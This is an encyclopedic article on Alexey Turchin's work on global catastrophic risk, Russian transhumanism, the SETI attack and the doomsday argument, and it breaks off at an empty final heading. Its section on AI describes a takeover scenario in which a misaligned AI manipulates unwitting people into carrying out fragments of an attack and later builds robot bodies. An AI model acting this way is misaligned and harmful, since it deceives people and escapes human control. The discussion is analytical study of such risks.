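# Alexey Turchin's Russian-language LiveJournal on global catastrophe, AI and immortality

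## The journal, its author and its Russian-speaking circle

Alexey Turchin (also spelled Alexei) is a Russian independent researcher and transhumanist who writes about human extinction, artificial intelligence and ways to overcome death. He kept a Russian-language journal under the name avturchin on LiveJournal, a blogging site that many Russian speakers used in the 2000s. His main Russian book, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, surveys the ways humanity could die out in the twenty-first century. What follows draws only on Turchin's books, articles and forum posts and on what other people have written about him and his circle, not on the journal's entries.

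Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would seriously damage human well-being across the world. Wars and plagues have caused destruction on that scale more than once, according to the publisher's description of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The term "existential risk" is narrower and means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A plague that kills a tenth of the world's people is a global catastrophe, but humanity can recover from it. A worldwide dictatorship that could never fall might count as an existential disaster even if it killed few people. Turchin's Russian usage blurs this distinction somewhat, since one book has "global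 catastrophe" in its title and "risks of human extinction" in its subtitle.

Turchin, a Muscovite born in 1973, studied physics and art history at Moscow State University and has been active in the Russian transhumanist movement since 2007, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's short biography, *Alexei Turchin*. The Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin* records that he worked from 2010 at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow. In 2012 he and Mikhail Batin, who led that foundation, published *Futurology. XXI Century*. Batin and Turchin (2012) argue that rapid technological progress leads to a choice between physical immortality and global catastrophe, the two subjects of Turchin's career, and that people may have to make that choice within this century.

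LiveJournal suited this kind of writing because an entry could be as long as an essay, readers could argue with one another in the comments, and a group could keep a shared community page. Comments are useful to an author who collects ways the world might end, because readers with specialist knowledge can add items or rebut them. Turchin later worked this way on LessWrong, an English-language forum about reasoning and AI, where he also posts as avturchin. In *A map typology of human extinction risks* he charted about 100 risks and asked readers which ones he had missed. Anyone whose idea was too dangerous to publish could send it privately or mention only that it existed. He had paid prizes for improvements to an earlier chart about prevention, but offered none this time because he feared making people too creative. One reader objected that the chart mixed extinction with the collapse of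 civilisation, and that fascism is not an existential risk. Turchin replied that he would move such items to a separate line for things that only change the probability of extinction. These examples come from LessWrong, and the journal may have worked differently.

### The Russian Transhumanist Movement

The movement that Turchin joined in 2007 was then about four years old. Its four organisers were Danila Medvedev, Valeria Pride, Igor Artuhov and Igor Kiriluk, according to an obituary note for Kiriluk, who died in 2022, in *avturchin's Shortform*, a page of brief notes on LessWrong. Kiriluk's main interest was paradise engineering, the use of technology to abolish suffering, and he translated the work of David Pearce, the British philosopher most closely associated with it. Around 2013 he organised the first Moscow meeting on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do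 the most good with limited resources. Turchin remembers that Kiriluk could look detached from reality but reacted to new ideas before anyone else, and that he introduced a great many visionaries, scientists and officials to one another.

Turchin was also interested in paradise engineering. His Russian novel *Walk in the Forest* is about an attempt to create a world without suffering, according to *Alexei Valerievich Turchin*, an undated profile from the Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with existential risks.

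Cheremnykh and Gubanov (2024) give a more institutional account of the movement's beginnings in *Трансгуманизм как общественное движение* ("Transhumanism as a Social Movement"), an article in a Russian humanities journal. They connect the movement to the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences and to the Russian Philosophical Society, and they date its public work from Bessmertie.ru, a website about immortality that D. Ryazanov created. They also identify Russian predecessors: followers of Nikolai Fedorov, the nineteenth-century thinker who wanted humanity to resurrect its dead, had been studying since 1993 what Russian cosmist philosophy could offer transhumanism. Both accounts date the movement's start to about 2003, and both may be right, since four friends can organise a group with help from an academic society. Turchin arrived four years after the events and wrote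 down his recollection of them some fifteen years after that.

Cheremnykh and Gubanov give no membership figure for the Russian movement, but they rank it second in number of participants, after the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and Pearce organised in 1998 and which has about 6,000 members. Cheremnykh and Gubanov judge that the Russian group cared chiefly about immortality, but the mission statement they quote also covers extinction. Its signatories hold that the world is changing so fast, and that uncontrolled "supertechnologies" are so dangerous, that humanity will perish if people do nothing. They propose instead to build a beautiful future together, "including for ourselves". Someone who wrote about both extinction and immortality was therefore well within the movement's programme.

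The Russian transhumanist movement had its own LiveJournal community. Transhumanismus.eu's *Organizations*, a directory of European transhumanist groups last modified in April 2010, links to it alongside the movement's website, mailing list, forum and group on the social network VKontakte. The directory has no LiveJournal links for groups in the other four countries; the Italians, for instance, used Facebook and LinkedIn. The directory contains nothing about Turchin's personal journal.

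### The translations

Turchin also helped translate the English literature on extinction into Russian. The Lifeboat Foundation says he is responsible for all the Russian translations on its site and lists five texts without naming their authors. The titles were translated into Russian and back into English, and some changed in the process. "Systematic errors that affect the risk assessment" appears to be *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), an American writer on AI who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Artificial intelligence as a factor in global risk" matches another chapter by Yudkowsky (2006). Both chapters were drafts for the Bostrom and Ćirković collection. The other three are Bostrom's paper on existential risks, his primer on the doomsday argument (which uses our position in human history to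 estimate how long humanity will last), and a short paper by Max Tegmark and Bostrom on how often a cosmic accident could destroy a planet.

There is direct evidence for one of the five. A Russian site named after the mathematician Sergei Kurdyumov hosts Bostrom's paper as *Угрозы существованию человечества. Анализ сценариев вымирания* ("Threats to the Existence of Humanity: An Analysis of Extinction Scenarios") and credits Alexey Valerievich Turchin as translator. In the title, Turchin avoided the adjective "existential" and wrote out what it meant. He also explained Bostrom's word "memetic" with a gloss about ideas that copy themselves. The site files the paper under philosophy and synergetics (the study of self-organising systems), which is some sign that the translation reached people with interests other than transhumanism.

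This paper gave readers without English a definition of existential disasters and a way to classify them. Bostrom divided them into sudden extinction, a permanent halt to development, a future that realises only a narrow part of what was possible, and a slow decay of what people value. He also made an argument about priorities, observing in a note that a million dollars could greatly increase the amount of research on existential risks but would make almost no difference if spent on world peace. Another note connects the movement's two concerns, extinction and personal death. Bostrom reasons that if a good future ought to contain a large share of the people now alive, then the 150,000 deaths that occur every day are already part of a catastrophe in progress. Turchin had to translate this reasoning word by word, though it is unclear whether he got the connection from Bostrom or already held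 it.

Yudkowsky's chapters covered psychology and warned about AI. Yudkowsky argues that if people destroy the world, they will most likely do so by mistake, because even reckless scientists and meddling governments need a world in which to pursue their goals. Ordinary errors of judgement are therefore relevant to the study of extinction. The chapter on AI begins with one such error, concluding too early that one understands AI, which Yudkowsky considered the greatest danger in the field.

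Russian readers of the translation of Bostrom's paper could follow its argument but could not easily check the literature behind it, because nearly all of the 104 items in its bibliography are in English. The doomsday primer, which Bostrom refers to in a note, is an exception because Turchin translated it too. It is unclear who needed the Russian versions. Years after the translations, Turchin told a reader that about 90 per cent of his Russian friends could read English. If the proportion was similar earlier, the translations probably mattered more to people outside his own group.

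Bostrom's paper was a founding text of what SJ Beard and Emile Torres call the first wave of existential risk studies. In their history of the field, this wave rested on a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook. The second grew out of longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions, and effective altruists did much to advance it. The third came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, likewise say that transhumanism unified the field in its first decade. Turchin's journal belongs with the first wave because of his outlook and the people he associated with. He kept that outlook after the field had moved on. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, an English article from 2018, he states at the start that he writes as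 a transhumanist, explaining that he expects a few super technologies, including nanotechnology and biotechnology, to shape the future.

### Reception of the book, and the newsletter

The documented responses are to Turchin's book and his English writing, so they don't show who read the journal. One early reader of the book was a geologist named Aranovich, a family friend whom Turchin asked to review it in 2008, as he recalls in *A map typology of human extinction risks*. They discussed a hypothetical probe, a drop of at least 60,000 tons of molten iron that would melt its way to the Earth's core. Ćirković had argued that such a probe could open a channel for material under enormous pressure and set off something like a giant volcanic eruption, killing all life. Aranovich replied that his institute had designed a cheaper version, a nuclear reactor that would sink through the mantle at 1,000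 kilometres a month, but had no money to build it. Turchin advised against building it. He was struck by how easily he had come across the idea. He reasoned that if a family friend outside the field knew of a new way to destroy humanity, scientists in other disciplines must know of many more.

The strongest sign of outside recognition is a foreword by Bostrom. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024, lists both the book, *Structure of the global catastrophe* (Turchin, 2008), self-published through Lulu, and Bostrom's contribution to it, *Parenthetical Word in Alexei Turchins Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (Bostrom, 2008). The second title is probably a mistranslation of *vvodnoe slovo*, which can mean either a parenthetical word in grammar or a few words of introduction. One of the two series editors is listed as "V. Prajd",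 very likely Valeria Pride of the Russian Transhumanist Movement. The foreword shows that the best-known author in the field was willing to put his name to the book. It is weaker as an independent verdict, because Turchin's own circle helped to edit the series and we don't know how much of the Russian text Bostrom had read.

There is less evidence from Russian academics. Cheremnykh and Gubanov discuss the movement, its website and its mission without mentioning Turchin. They also quote a sceptic, O. V. Polyakova, who describes transhumanists as something like a hobby club whose ideas interest only people who already share them. They disagree with her and think the wider movement has visibly affected culture. But most of their evidence is a list of organisations and their aims, which is better evidence that such groups exist than that outsiders listen to them.

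Turchin has said that his attempts to translate the book into English went badly, and that he was slowly turning its contents into articles instead. He also began to report on Russia for English readers in a newsletter. Its first issue is dated 9 September 2019 in *Alexei Turchin*, his feed on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog. He explained his reasons in *Russian x-risks newsletter summer 2019* (2019) ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He argued that Russia combines advanced technology with poor management, a high tolerance for risk and a race to match the West and China in arms. He also argued that most work on prevention takes place in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and that good policy there may not help if the catastrophe starts somewhere else. He added, without giving a source, that Russia has ten times as many air and road accidents as developed countries.

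The first issue covered a fire on the nuclear submarine Losharik, a nuclear accident near Severodvinsk, forest fires in Siberia and the enthusiasm for AI at Russia's largest state bank. Turchin sometimes played the news down. CNN had reported that the Severodvinsk accident might involve a doomsday weapon, but he thought it more likely involved a small reactor for a cruise missile, which cannot end the world. He also noted the death of Nikolai Kardashev, the astronomer who devised a scale for ranking civilisations by their energy use. Turchin had spoken a couple of times at Kardashev's seminar about the dangers of contact with aliens. One reader found the issue interesting but thought that the Kardashev item, and another about Vladimir Putin's claim that wind turbines harm worms, had little to do with existential risk.

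Turchin planned to publish an issue every three months and roughly kept to that schedule. *Russian x-risks newsletter fall 2020* (2020) was the seventh issue, and he was still publishing in September 2021, when *Russian x-risks newsletter summer 2021* (avturchin, 2021) appeared. In the comments on that issue, a reader asked for the source of his statement that two of Russia's three Covid vaccines had almost no effect, having found only concerns about missing trials.

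## How a global catastrophe could happen, and the part AI would play

*Structure of the Global Catastrophe* first came out in 2008, and the Moscow publisher URSS issued an edition in 2010. Turchin later covered the same subject in charts he calls roadmaps. He told a LessWrong reader that the content was mostly the same but that charts attracted more interest than text, so he planned to put one at the start of each chapter. In the charts, his articles and his slides, he explains how he thinks a catastrophe could begin and spread, and why he worries about AI most.

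### Classifying the risks

After his talk with the geologist Aranovich, Turchin arranged his 2015 chart of extinction risks like a periodic table, hoping it would help him predict risks nobody had thought of. One axis shows the basic mechanism of each risk, and the other shows the historical period in which it could happen. He also graded each risk as main, possible or hypothetical. He relied on the American inventor Ray Kurzweil for the periods. Kurzweil expects exponential growth in technology to produce "super technologies" around the middle of this century.

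The comparison with chemistry is overstated. Mendeleev could leave gaps for undiscovered elements because chemical properties recur in a regular pattern. There is no reason to think that the ways humanity could die out follow such a pattern, so an empty cell in Turchin's chart may mark an overlooked danger or a combination that cannot occur. The chart also depends on Kurzweil's forecast, so if a technology arrives 20 years earlier than predicted, its risks belong in a different period.

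In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin divides the sources of danger into actors and technologies, and a catastrophe becomes possible when a dangerous actor obtains a dangerous technology. His examples include a terrorist with a virus, a dictator building a doomsday machine, and an AI programmer who overestimates his ability to control what he has made. Natural disasters such as supervolcanoes have "zero actor". As technology advances, it becomes cheaper, more dangerous and more widely available.

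Preventing a catastrophe gets harder as more actors become able to cause one, even if people stay as careful as they were. Suppose each actor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 such actors, the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 10 per cent. With 10,000, it is about 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real actors influence one another.

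One disaster can also make another more likely or more deadly, so a chain of disasters could cause extinction even if no single one would be enough. Turchin points out that a world war could lead to the use or development of new weapons. If such a war wrecked industry, the survivors would at first live by scavenging what the old factories had made. An economy like that keeps shrinking and teaches people few useful skills. An epidemic or a few years of failed harvests, which a rich civilisation would have survived, could then kill everyone who was left.

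The chain is relevant to one reader's complaint that the 2015 chart mixed extinction with the collapse of civilisation. The reader noticed that the chart had no place for voluntary extinction, and gave resource depletion as an example of something that cannot kill everyone. Turchin's separate line for such "second level risks" keeps the two categories apart. But a table that gives each risk its own cell does not show the order of events, which is the source of danger in a chain.

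Errors of judgement make all this harder to see. One is observation selection. People can only look back on a history that somebody survived, so natural disasters seem rarer than they are. Another is overconfidence, as in the case of the AI programmer. Turchin (2014) included two errors that look like caution among the "bad plans" in *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, a chart he revised until 2017. One is to do nothing about extinction because we can't measure its probability, and the other is to stop studying it because the research itself adds to the risk.

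### Probabilities and colours

Turchin put probabilities on the 2015 chart, in columns for 2030 and 2050. When a reader asked how he had arrived at them, he replied that they were "more or less arbitrary". He argued that human extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to observe it, so a probability can only express how much weight we give to one scenario relative to another. He had chosen figures to show that the risks are high and growing, and that they total about 50 per cent. He took the total from other authors, citing the philosopher John Leslie for 30 per cent in 200 years and the astronomer Martin Rees for 50 per cent in 100 years.

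This is candid, but the figures can't be evidence that the risks are high, since Turchin picked them to illustrate that they are. The total is not much better supported. Leslie's 1996 estimate was 30 per cent over five centuries, not two. Rees gave our present civilisation, not the species, no better than even odds of surviving this century. Turchin read this as an estimate of extinction, repeating the confusion that his other reader had complained about.

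He later tried a less precise format. Turchin and Denkenberger (2021), in *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, say that probabilities of existential risks are ambiguous and leave out some of what matters about them. They propose six colours instead, modelled on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how worrying an asteroid is. They rate AI red. Full-scale nuclear war, nanotechnology and synthetic biology are orange, and asteroids are green. A politician can act on a colour without accepting a precise probability, but somebody still has to judge how likely each risk is before choosing its colour. That judgement is based on telescope observations and orbits for asteroids, but on an argument about what a future machine would do for AI.

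### How an AI could take over

That argument comes largely from Yudkowsky. In his 2006 chapter on AI, he described a system that improves its own design and then uses its greater ability to improve it again, an idea he traced to the mathematician I. J. Good. Its goals need not improve along with its intelligence. If its makers gave it the wrong goal, it would pursue that goal more and more competently, and it would treat people as material to use or obstacles to remove, even if it didn't hate them. Yudkowsky also explained how a program without a body could act in the physical world by getting people to carry out steps for it without telling them why.

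Turchin adopted this framework and worked on its later stages. In *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, a September 2021 article in the magazine proto.life, he imagines an AI that splits an attack on humanity into a huge number of small tasks and gives them to people who may not know what they are contributing to. He expects the attacker to be an "adolescent" AI, already superintelligent but not fully trained. At the height of its power it might build itself a body from swarms of tiny robots.

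Elsewhere he argues that any AI that takes over the world, even a benevolent one, must at some stage be a military AI. A hostile AI in control of the world would prevent anyone from building another, so there would be no second attempt. AI differs in this way from most of the other dangers on his charts. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but the first serious AI accident could leave them no chance to do so.

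Two critics answered him in the same article. Stephen Holler, a physicist at Fordham University, said that a destructive AI would probably not be acting wilfully, since it only follows its code. His objection applies more to the word "malicious" than to the scenario, which requires a badly chosen goal but no ill will. Paul Shepherd, founder of the company We Build Bots, made a more relevant point. He thought AI would need a lot of human input for a long time, so a catastrophe within ten years was unrealistic.

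Turchin said that a global catastrophe would most probably not happen in the next 100 years but could happen in as little as ten. His chart of prevention plans puts high-tech defences, such as an AI that guards humanity, between 2050 and 2100. On his shortest estimate, the catastrophe could happen almost 20 years before the earliest of these defences.

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that we see no sign of aliens although there seem to be plenty of places for them to live. One possible answer is a "Great Filter", an obstacle that stops nearly every civilisation before it spreads through space. In *Внеземной разум и глобальные риски* ("Extraterrestrial Intelligence and Global Risks"), Russian slides from May 2019, Turchin follows the researcher Katja Grace in arguing that hostile AI cannot be this filter. An AI that killed its makers could still colonise space, build enormous structures and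 send radio signals, so we would see it.

He also works out what a future filter would have to do. He expects humanity to be able to build self-copying space probes within 100 to 1,000 years, so the filter must act before then, and it must stop every civilisation. Nuclear war fails this test because some civilisations would presumably avoid it, while exhaustion of resources or a "crisis of complexity" might pass. This reasoning removes one possible reason for suspecting AI, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. It also assumes that an AI would keep running after its makers were dead. An AI that destroyed them and then broke down would leave the sky just as silent.

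### The SETI attack

If alien AIs can outlive their makers, they might also reach us. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mostly involves listening for radio signals, and Turchin uses the term "SETI attack" for a message that carries a hostile AI. He credits the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who used the idea in fiction in 1961, and the physicist Richard Carrigan, who later asked whether scientists should treat alien signals as a possible source of infection. After earlier versions, Turchin published his own analysis in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in 2018.

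The argument's premise is that aliens exist but cannot colonise space quickly. If they could, they would arrive in person and not need to send messages. Turchin doubts this premise more than any other, and he notes that the attack makes sense only for certain combinations of distance and travel speed. His slides also cite Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who described how a civilisation could spread even between galaxies. If they are right, the danger is a wave of machines moving at close to the speed of light. Turchin puts the chance of it reaching Earth at one in five billion per year in the slides and one in ten billion in a chart at the end.

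The next premise is that some civilisation, or the AI that replaced it, broadcasts the design of a computer and a program to run on it. Turchin thinks radio is the easiest way for an alien AI to copy itself. Like a virus, a message that makes its receivers pass it on will also spread further than one that does not. He allows that some civilisations might transmit useful knowledge, such as the design of a safe energy source, and that the first message we receive might be of this kind. But he says a hostile message could pose as a helpful one, and we would have no obvious way to tell them apart.

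People on Earth must then build the computer and run the program. They could refuse, or study the message without running it. But anyone with a suitable antenna can receive the signal, so one government might lock the recording away while a rival or a group of enthusiasts ran the program.

Finally, the program must take control of the planet and turn it into another transmitter. The reasons to doubt that an AI built by humans could take over apply here too, except that the alien program may have done this many times before.

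Turchin gives the whole scenario a probability of 1 per cent, but neither the slides nor the chart contains a calculation. If the four steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 32 per cent to give that figure. That seems high for the first step, since nobody has found evidence of aliens.

Turchin advises putting off the search until we have our own AI. Sending messages to the stars worries him much less, although Stephen Hawking warned against answering a signal. He argues that aliens who live within 1,000 light years and can travel between stars would have visited already. Those further away could not respond for at least 2,000 years, which gives us time to prepare, and nearby aliens who cannot travel between stars probably have no fast weapons either. The argument assumes that aliens who could come would have come, and his own slides include the possibility that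 they are here and hiding.

### Plans to prevent a catastrophe or survive one

Turchin doubts that anyone can defend against dangers one at a time, because we never know whether we have listed them all. He therefore prefers general measures, which he orders by a method from nuclear safety engineering, where each plan is a backup for the one before. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe. Plan B is to survive it by making society more resilient, escaping into space or hiding in refuges. Plan C is to leave records, perhaps on the Moon, from which a later civilisation could revive humanity. Plan D is a set of improbable ideas, such as asking aliens for help. Turchin thinks people should prepare all four at once.

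Plans to prevent or survive a catastrophe can interfere with one another. For global warming, Turchin says, Plan A is to cut emissions and Plan B is to remove carbon from the air. Plan B may be easier, because cutting emissions requires many countries to agree, but promoting it discourages them from trying. Refuges may also undermine prevention. Turchin and a co-author, Green, estimated that converting submarines into shelters would cost between one million and a hundred billion dollars, depending on how far the project went, and would take 5 to 30 years. The expensive versions might compete with prevention for money, though the cheap ones hardly would.

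Plan A is essentially to control dangerous actors and technologies. That control could come from an international authority, from citizens who monitor one another, or from a superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposes the last of these, a benevolent "Friendly AI" able to stop every other risk. Turchin points out that "the best instrument of risk prevention is itself the main risk". Such a system would have to work on the first attempt, which he considers very unlikely. Yet he thinks all versions of Plan A lead to nearly the same worldwide system of surveillance and control, based on some form of AI. On this view, humanity cannot escape the dangers of AI by choosing a different plan, though it may be able to choose how much power to put in a single system.

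Turchin's uncertainty shows in his chart of plans, where he wrote "bad plan?" next to both world takeover and the early creation of AI. He listed choosing how humanity goes extinct among the definitely bad plans. Within that plan, he preferred an unfriendly AI to a pandemic, because an AI would at least remember humanity, might simulate its past and could keep some human values, while a virus would keep nothing.

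### Letters to a future AI

If the first attempt at Friendly AI will probably fail, it makes sense to ask what could still be done with an unfriendly one. Turchin's response is a letter to a future AI. He was regularly updating it by 2021, and proto.life divided the letter's arguments into five kinds.

Part of the letter appeals to the AI's self-interest. Turchin tells the AI that cooperating with people will improve its chances of reaching any goal it may have. He adds that human bodies contain very few atoms worth taking, while living people could help the AI simulate the histories of other civilisations and so prepare for meeting them. He is right about the atoms, but people also need farmland, air and a tolerable climate, so an AI that wanted the Earth's resources would have to give up much more than the matter in our bodies to keep us alive. Shepherd thought the AI could make better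 workers for itself anyway.

The "great universal deal" brings aliens into the appeal. Turchin compares it to a family, in which parents care for their children, who later care for their own. Minds that have never met could keep to a similar arrangement, and an alien AI would judge ours by how it had treated its makers. This gives our AI a reason to treat us well only if it expects to meet alien AIs and expects them to find out how it treated us.

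Elsewhere in the letter, Turchin tries to create doubt by asking the AI how it can be sure that it is not in a simulation in which humans are testing its benevolence. Holler replied that an AI that knew we were only code would have no reason to spare us. But Turchin's argument relies on the possibility that someone outside is watching the AI, which could restrain it whatever it thought of us. Turchin also includes "philosophical landmines", problems so hard that they might halt the AI forever. Holler did not believe that an argument would stop a system bent on growth. The landmines also make the letter's offer of cooperation somewhat less appealing, because they are an attempt to disable the AI reading it.

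A superintelligence could presumably think of these arguments without Turchin's help. His picture of an adolescent AI partly answers this objection, because a young system might act before it had considered every reason not to. The AI's doubt about whether it is in a simulation would also remain, since knowing the argument does not tell it whether anyone is watching. The objection is stronger against the offers of cooperation, because a mature AI could judge whether they are sound without being sent a letter. Turchin puts the chance of turning such an AI friendly at 1 per cent. Shepherd would rather persuade people now, so that nobody has to bargain with an AI later.

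## The doomsday argument and the bias of surviving observers

The doomsday argument derives a figure from our place in human history, so it needs no list of dangers, unlike Turchin's 2015 chart. Turchin translated Bostrom's primer on the argument and kept returning to the subject. He also made another argument, about what survivors can learn from the past, which is easy to confuse with the doomsday argument but rests on different premises.

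### Gott's rule

The American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the simplest version in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He applied to time the assumption that we do not occupy a special place in the universe. Suppose we come across something at a random moment of its existence, and call the fraction of its lifetime that has already passed r. Every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The thing's future equals its past multiplied by (1 − r)/r. With 95 per cent probability r lies between 0.025 and 0.975, so the future lasts between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past.

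*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. Dividing and multiplying that age by 39 gives a future of between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years. In a PBS interview, Gott pointed out that this is in line with other mammal species, which last two million years on average. The result is bleak only for people who expect humanity to settle the galaxy and last for billions of years.

The forecast is bleaker if one counts births instead of years. The population has grown so much that a randomly chosen human probably lives late in the species' history. In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, a draft from about 2019, Turchin assumes 100 billion births so far and concludes that there is a 95 per cent probability that the total will never reach 2 trillion. If the population settled at 10 billion people who each lived 100 years, humanity would reach that total in roughly 20,000 years, about 1/400 of Gott's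 upper limit.

Gott tested his rule on things that end more often than species do. He reports in *Space Longevity* that 313 world leaders were in power on the day his paper came out, and that the 95 per cent formula had succeeded for 94.55 per cent of them, with one case undecided. His most famous example is the Berlin Wall, which he saw in 1969, when it was eight years old. The rule gives a 50 per cent probability that something will last for another one third to three times its current age. The wall fell within that range, 20 years later, having lasted another two and a half times its age in 1969. Turchin later told the story with the date 1975, which makes the prediction look exact, because the wall was then 14 years old and lasted another 14.

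The leaders show that the rule works for a large group when we ignore everything else we know about its members, but it can fail badly for a case we know something about. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) granted Gott "a grain of truth" but denied that the rule had universal predictive power. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs, all over ten years old, that it would not live to twice its age. Turchin complains that Caves picked only old dogs. But Caves could pick them because he knew how long dogs live, and anyone with that knowledge should use it. Bostrom makes the same objection in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, with the example of a terrorist who has already packed explosives to blow up Stonehenge and so should not expect it to stand for thousands more years. We also know a good deal about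 humanity's prospects, including that it has nuclear weapons.

### Carter and Leslie's version

The physicist Brandon Carter had the idea before Gott but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie first published it in 1989. Their version starts from what we already believe about the risks and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability using evidence. The evidence is one's birth rank, or position in the order in which humans are born.

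Take a birth rank of 100 billion and suppose there are only two possibilities, a total of 200 billion humans or a total of 200 trillion. After studying the risks, someone gives the smaller total a probability of 1 per cent. If that person is a random human, the chance of having exactly this rank is 1 in 200 billion under the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion under the larger. The rank is therefore 1,000 times more likely if humanity ends early. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance:

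(0.01 × 1,000) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) = 10 ÷ 10.99 ≈ 0.91

The probability of the smaller total rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. Bostrom starts from 5 per cent and gets about 98 per cent. Estimates of the rank range from about 50 to 100 billion, but the choice does not affect the result as long as the rank is below both totals.

Leslie stressed that this is a shift in probability, not a proof that the end is near. Someone who first gave the smaller total a one in a million chance would end up giving it about one in a thousand. He also thought people could improve the odds by taking the dangers more seriously. The size of the shift depends on which totals one compares, and comparing only two leaves out everything in between.

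### Is anyone a random human?

Critics of the doomsday argument accept Bayes' rule but dispute treating oneself as a random draw from all humans, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. Scientific American explains the assumption's appeal with an image of everyone who will ever live lined up in order of birth. Half of them stand in the middle half of the line, and without evidence to the contrary we have no reason to think we are at the very front.

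Bostrom compares this with an urn that holds either ten numbered balls or a million. If you draw ball number 7, you should be almost certain that the urn holds ten. This works because you can say what you would have expected before you looked at the ball. The doomsday argument would require you to imagine knowing all about asteroids and germ warfare but not your own birth rank. Bostrom tries to construct such a case by supposing that humanity is one of a million intelligent species, so that you cannot tell your rank among all of them. The attempt fails because you would still know your rank among humans. He concludes that a sceptic can reasonably refuse to treat birth rank like the number on the ball until somebody finds a better case. He thinks the argument ultimately fails, but that most of the published refutations fail too.

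Another problem is that future people do not exist yet, so nobody can be drawn from a set that includes them. Leslie took this seriously enough to argue that the future is largely fixed. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* objects that we know much more about ourselves than that we are intelligent beings. If we leave out a fact that makes us unusual, such as living early, we should expect strange results.

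Some of those results look like magic. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, a world government resolves to multiply the population by ten if a certain disaster happens. The resolution would make our early birth ranks less likely in a future with the disaster, so doomsday reasoning implies that the resolution alone makes the disaster about ten times less probable. Turchin answers that some theories of rational choice accept equally odd conclusions in other puzzles. But he admits that nobody could find a mechanism for such a resolution to work, and he does not recommend trying it.

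### Choosing the reference class

Even someone who accepts random sampling has to say who is in the set, which philosophers call the reference class. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that one person can do two overlapping calculations, one for *Homo sapiens* and one for the whole genus *Homo*. It treats birth rank as only slightly informative about the total number of births.

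Turchin's draft shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference class. His one-sided limit on the future is 19 times the past, instead of Gott's 39. This gives a limit of about four million years from now for the species and about 100,000 years for civilisation, which he takes to be 5,000 years old. If the class is people who know about the doomsday argument, perhaps 10,000 so far, the limit falls in the twenty-fourth century.

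Leslie replies that no single class is correct, because the choice depends on what one wants to know. Someone asking about two-armed humans can count those and leave out descendants with three arms. Turchin concludes that each calculation predicts the end of its own class. This removes the contradiction between the different dates, but it also means that the predicted end need not be a catastrophe. Biological humans might stop being born because machines or altered descendants had replaced them, and people who know the argument might disappear because somebody had refuted it. *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (Gwern, 2025) humorously applies the rule to mentions of the argument on LessWrong. There had been 44 in 16 years, so one should expect them to stop around 2041.

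### The reply from existence

The best-known way to cancel the shift is the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for a world with many observers, just as winning a raffle prize is evidence that there were many prizes. In the example above, the larger total is 1,000 times the smaller one, so your existence makes it 1,000 times more probable relative to the smaller one, while your early birth rank makes it 1,000 times less probable. The two effects cancel, and the probability of the smaller total returns to 1 per cent.

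Olum defends this reply in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. Its drawback is that it seems to let us answer questions about cosmology without making observations. Suppose physicists cannot decide between a universe with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion. On the self-indication assumption, a philosopher could tell them that they don't need to run an experiment, because the bigger universe is already a trillion times more likely. Bostrom calls this person the presumptuous philosopher. Defenders can accept the conclusion, but most people find it about as hard to believe as the doomsday argument itself.

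Turchin has another answer. He thinks the self-indication assumption is generally valid but "uses all its power" to show that we live in an infinite universe where every possible observer exists. After that, our existence can't favour one possibility over another, so we have to go back to self-sampling to work out where we are. This step depends on such a universe existing. It also requires a way to compare infinite numbers of observers, which he does not supply.

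The reply also fails to refute every version of the argument. Katja Grace used self-indication to argue that the Great Filter probably lies ahead of us. Many more civilisations reach our stage if the filter comes late than if it comes early, so a rule that favours worlds with more observers in our position favours a late filter. Turchin compares two hypotheses, that the observable universe contains one civilisation and that it contains millions that destroy themselves. He gives them equal starting probabilities and ends with 0.999999 for the second. He considers this the strongest form of the doomsday argument. The figure depends, however, on these being the only two explanations for why we detect no other civilisations.

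The fourth version in his draft, after those of Gott, Carter and Grace, is the universal doomsday argument of Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, which concerns civilisations in general. If long-lived civilisations contained most of the people who ever exist anywhere, a random person would probably live in the later part of one. We do not, so such civilisations must be rare. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin later calculated our own chance of lasting. It is about 7 per cent if a long-lived civilisation has a million times as many members as a short-lived one and every possible share of long-lived civilisations is considered equally likely at the outset. With less favourable assumptions it becomes vanishingly small. This version avoids sampling from the future of one planet, but it still relies on self-sampling, so the reply from existence also applies to it.

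### What survivors cannot see

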